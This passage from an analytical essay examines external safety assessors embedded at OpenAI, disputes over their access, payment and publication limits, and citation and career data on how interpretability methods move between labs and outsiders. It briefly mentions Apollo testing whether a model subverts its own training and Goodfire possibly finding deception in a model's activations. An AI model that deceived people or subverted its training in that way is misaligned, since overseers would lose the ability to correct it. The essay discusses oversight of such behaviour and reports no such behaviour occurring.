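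These terms are more open than some earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts with outside testers. One contract defined both its own terms and the tester's work product as confidential. Testers needed written approval before publishing. Transluce and Apollo can now tell readers what conditions they worked under, which makes it easier to judge a report that finds nothing wrong.

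Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes the extra help with interpretability. Of the four assessments, Goodfire's is the closest to a service performed on a lab's own models, and it may well change OpenAI's training more than the other three do.

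### Complaints about access

Critics mainly object that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' scope is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that talking to staff helps outsiders find their blind spots.

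If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. An employee with a complaint about management might therefore prefer to say nothing.

Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knows the work firsthand because he was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI later fired him, so he may have reason to resent the company.

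OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

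The suppliers partly agree with the critics. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's and calls the pilot a first step. It plans to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but the details aren't final.

Apollo's complaint is more serious. By 4 December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, had said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

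Narrow access is a particular problem for claims like the ones Apollo is testing. One clear case of a model subverting its training would disprove the claim that models don't do this, but finding none in one part of one model's training is little evidence about the rest. Researchers at Nightingale similarly warn that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

The pilot also falls short of GovAI's proposals because six weeks or four months is not continuous assessment. However, Transluce's terms do include a clear way to escalate disputes.

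### Does money make suppliers less candid?

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. Transluce is not accepting payment for the current pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the workspace.

A rule against paying for good results removes only the crudest incentive. Assessors also want to be invited back, including Transluce, which hopes for broader access next year. Refusing payment helps, but access is still valuable to an organisation whose reputation depends on seeing what others can't.

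Ownership could have a stronger effect, because an investor benefits when the supplier's value rises and may have some say in its decisions. Still, Goodfire has published criticism that was awkward for Anthropic, including Aranguri and Bloom's objection to one of its steering vectors and Cammarata's essay. But these disputes are about research methods, so they are weak evidence about whether Goodfire would publish a finding that could delay an investor's product.

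METR is a better test, because its findings can affect how people regulate a lab. Its work with Anthropic shows that hosting an assessor does not guarantee a lab a favorable report. In November 2026, a month after six METR employees began working with Anthropic's internal tools, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. NPR reports that this raised concern about how close the top companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI, and led to calls for new regulation.

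The restrictions on publication are probably a bigger problem than payment, at least for interpretability. If Goodfire finds a sign of deception in the activations of an unreleased model, OpenAI's researchers will learn of it first. They could fix the problem, which is the main reason to have Goodfire there. But outsiders would need access to the same activations to check the finding, and so far none of the other three assessors has clearly been assigned to examine them.

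## What do citations and career moves show about who builds on whom?

The evidence of influence so far comes from individual tools. Citation counts could show whether those cases are typical, but no published study appears to measure how often frontier labs and outside researchers cite each other, either in interpretability or in AI safety as a whole. Several studies measure something close to this.

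### Published counts

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with six American universities. The study used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. Each of the three frontier labs had more citations for this work than any of the universities. Across all their papers on generative AI, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22.

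These figures measure how much attention lab papers get, but not who cites them. A citation of an Anthropic paper counts the same whether it comes from Stanford or from another team at Anthropic. The sample also leaves out nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and EleutherAI, which did much of the outside work on interpretability.

The method Strauss and colleagues use can also leave out outsiders' share of papers written jointly with a lab. They divide each paper and its citations among the authors' institutions, so if two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half the credit. The transcoder paper had one author each at Yale, Columbia and DeepMind. DeepMind would get a third of the credit and outsiders none, because neither Yale nor Columbia is among the six universities.

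The data can also have large gaps. OpenAlex, the public index that supplied most of the papers, had none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected those from the company's website. They also noticed that one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations seemed to be missing. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations by about 73%.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, ranks Google first by number of safety articles, followed by Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It ranks Carnegie Mellon first by number of highly cited safety articles. So whether companies or universities seem to lead depends partly on the definitions and the index used.

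A high citation count also doesn't show that a paper started a new line of research. Chow and Poon, in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, examined 399,881 AI papers from 2010 to 2021. After statistical adjustment, an industry paper had a 19.3% chance of being among the most cited tenth of its year, compared with 9.4% for an academic paper. They also used a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work but mostly ignore the older works it cites. Academic papers had a 10.3% chance of reaching the top tenth on this index, compared with 7.8% for industry papers. This would fit a pattern in which outsiders start ideas and labs popularize them, but the data cover all of AI and end before most of the tools discussed here existed.

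Hiring can produce part of the citation gap between industry and academic papers. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that industry papers were cited far more often, but warned that companies may be hiring the most successful academics. Those academics' later papers then count as industry papers.

Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) came closest to studying citation flow in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*. They compared the methods and datasets in academic and industry papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022 and traced citations in both directions. The two sides became more similar, especially after major changes in technology, and the exchange became more balanced as academia's dominance weakened. Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis for interpretability.

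### Two lists of references

A small count can at least show what such a study would find in individual papers. The table below covers DeepMind's technical paper on Gemma Scope 2 (2025) and Anthropic's paper on the Jacobian lens (2026), under these rules:

- Affiliations are those at the time of the cited work, and only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI count as frontier labs.
- General machine learning doesn't count. This removes 7 of the 52 references in the Gemma Scope 2 paper, such as the one for a standard training algorithm.
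- Work led by outsiders with a frontier-lab employee among the authors has its own row, which includes fellowship papers.
- For the Jacobian lens, the count covers only the 13 methods for transformers that the paper discusses as related lenses or linear approximations. The paper's public bibliography file is too untidy to count directly. It lists some works twice, and others, such as a review of optical illusions, have no obvious connection to the paper.

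| Who did the cited work | Gemma Scope 2 | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| The same lab | 5 | 2 |
| Another frontier lab | 11 | 0 |
| Outsiders with a frontier-lab co-author | 8 | 0 |
| Outsiders alone | 19 | 10 |
| Unclear, because Neel Nanda was between labs | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 13 |

Outsiders alone account for 42% of the references in the first column and 77% of the methods in the second. The second figure is higher partly because it covers only methods closely related to the lens, and most of those derive from the logit lens, which was an outsider's idea. A few entries could move to a different row because some academics have also held posts at Google.

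However, the release did not build on all 19 of the outside works it cites. McDougall and colleagues cite the Harvard paper on steering towards truth only as an example of a technique that takes fewer resources than training dictionaries. At least six of the 19 appear in a list of open problems, as starting points for other people's research. The release used something from at least three: two papers on end-to-end training and the website Neuronpedia.

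The list also omits two papers on methods that DeepMind used: the one that introduced Matryoshka training and the one on BatchTopK, which DeepMind tried for models that span several layers. For skip transcoders, McDougall and colleagues credit Dunefsky's group instead of EleutherAI. A citation count would therefore understate outside influence here.

Counting references by employer understates self-citation. Only 5 of the 45 references are DeepMind's own work, but 17 share at least one author with the Gemma Scope 2 paper. Nanda is an author of 15 of those, and the other two are Anthropic papers that list Callum McDougall, the first author of Gemma Scope 2. Nanda is listed last, the usual position for a supervisor, on six of the eight papers by outsiders with a lab co-author.

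Of the 45 references, 17 point to forum posts, company research sites, software or websites. Some of these works also exist as preprints, but an index that covers only formal papers could miss more than a third of the list.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) avoids some of these problems by counting co-authorships, on the grounds that co-authors engage fully with each other's research while citations are a noisy signal. But co-authorship misses influence that comes from reading, such as Apollo's influence on DeepMind through end-to-end training.

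### Four careers

Researchers who move between institutions can bring methods with them that citations don't record. The dates below come mostly from papers, so they show when someone was at an institution but not exactly when they arrived.

| Researcher | Affiliations | What moved with them |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic, 2021; independent, 2022; Google DeepMind, by 2024 | The design of Garcon, to outsiders; attribution patching, to DeepMind |
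| Hoagy Cunningham | EleutherAI and MATS, 2023; Anthropic, by May 2024 | Experience with sparse autoencoders |
| Arthur Conmy | Independent, 2023; Google DeepMind, by April 2024 | Experience with automated circuit discovery |
| Subhash Kantamneni | MIT, February 2025; Anthropic, by May 2026 | Strict comparison with simple baselines |

Nanda is the clearest example of a researcher who moved methods both into and out of frontier labs. Nanda was hired from outside, but two of those methods, the Garcon design and attribution patching, started at Anthropic.

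Anthropic already had the idea of using sparse autoencoders when it hired Cunningham. It gained someone with experience training them on real models, which probably saved time, rather than a new method. Cunningham later worked there on classifiers that reuse Claude's activations, which is quite different work.

There is even less evidence that Conmy brought automated circuit discovery into regular use at DeepMind. Conmy's published work there has mostly been on sparse autoencoders, and the Gemma Scope 2 paper doesn't cite the circuit-discovery paper. DeepMind did borrow a detail from a paper on attribution patching that Conmy co-wrote, but it could have done so without hiring anyone.

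Kantamneni brought a standard of evidence more than a technique, and Anthropic might have applied it anyway, since its auditing games already existed.

Joshua Engels, who moved from MIT to DeepMind, is a better example of a researcher bringing a technique to a lab, because DeepMind's probes for Gemini use a design from a paper he co-wrote with Kantamneni. But the citation and the move happened together, so it is impossible to tell whether DeepMind needed Engels himself or only the paper.

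Researchers also move between frontier labs. Jeff Wu co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders, and Sharkey and colleagues listed Wu at Anthropic in January 2025. So an idea from outside the labs can reach a second lab through someone who learned it at the first.

### MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

Many of these moves pass through two training programmes, MATS (the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme) and Anthropic's Fellows Program. *Mechanistic?* (2024) calls MATS a key point of entry since 2021 for new interpretability researchers from outside machine learning, and names the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, as a supporter of the programme. MATS pairs its scholars with mentors, some of whom work at frontier labs. Anthropic funds its Fellows Program and provides mentors from its staff.

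MATS supported work on activation oracles and the Assistant axis, and two of its scholars helped Nanda test the Jacobian lens. Anthropic's fellows wrote circuit-tracer and developed persona vectors, turn-averaged sparse autoencoders and the first version of the natural language autoencoder. Temporary researchers have therefore contributed to a notable share of the tools Anthropic now uses or releases.

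It is harder to tell who chose the topics. Mentors clearly influence the choice, because they help select fellows and know which problems their employer cares about. The turn-averaged autoencoder, for instance, is a direct response to a practical problem in auditing long conversations. But the method can still come from the fellow, as the natural language autoencoder did.

Authorship counts also reflect the importance of mentors. By an automated count, MATS led 48 of the safety papers accepted at three major machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, and DeepMind led 42, but 107 had at least one DeepMind author. Counting only lead institutions therefore makes DeepMind look much less involved. Both counts leave out the blog posts and preprints in which much of this research appears.

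### Does hiring drain the outside field?

Across AI as a whole, the share of new doctoral graduates going into industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share going into academia fell from 41.6% to 20.0%, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Zhao and colleagues. Interpretability may not follow the same pattern, but the labs offer its researchers the same attractions of high pay, ample computing power and access to the best models.

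A researcher's move into a lab can benefit everyone who works on methods. Someone who has tested an idea on a small open model can then try it on Claude or Gemini, and may publish the results. Nanda has also kept supervising people outside DeepMind, so the field did not lose a mentor when DeepMind hired him. Some researchers leave labs, as Nanda did in 2022. Nick Cammarata left OpenAI and later joined Goodfire.

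New researchers are replacing many of those who leave. The same conference count found 101 safety papers in 2023 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. Interpretability was the largest subject over the period. But even a fast-growing field loses expertise when experienced researchers leave, because new students haven't spent years learning which results to distrust.

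The loss is probably greater for independent criticism than for invention. Kantamneni and Engels, who criticised sparse autoencoders while at MIT, both now work for labs whose tools an outside critic might want to test. They can still publish unwelcome results, but their employers have a say in what they release.

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that both companies and universities published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and that the fall was particularly steep at DeepMind. They mention reports that DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons, though its shift towards product work may explain part of the fall. If labs publish less, an outsider who joins one still brings in a method, but the people who helped develop it may never see the improved version.
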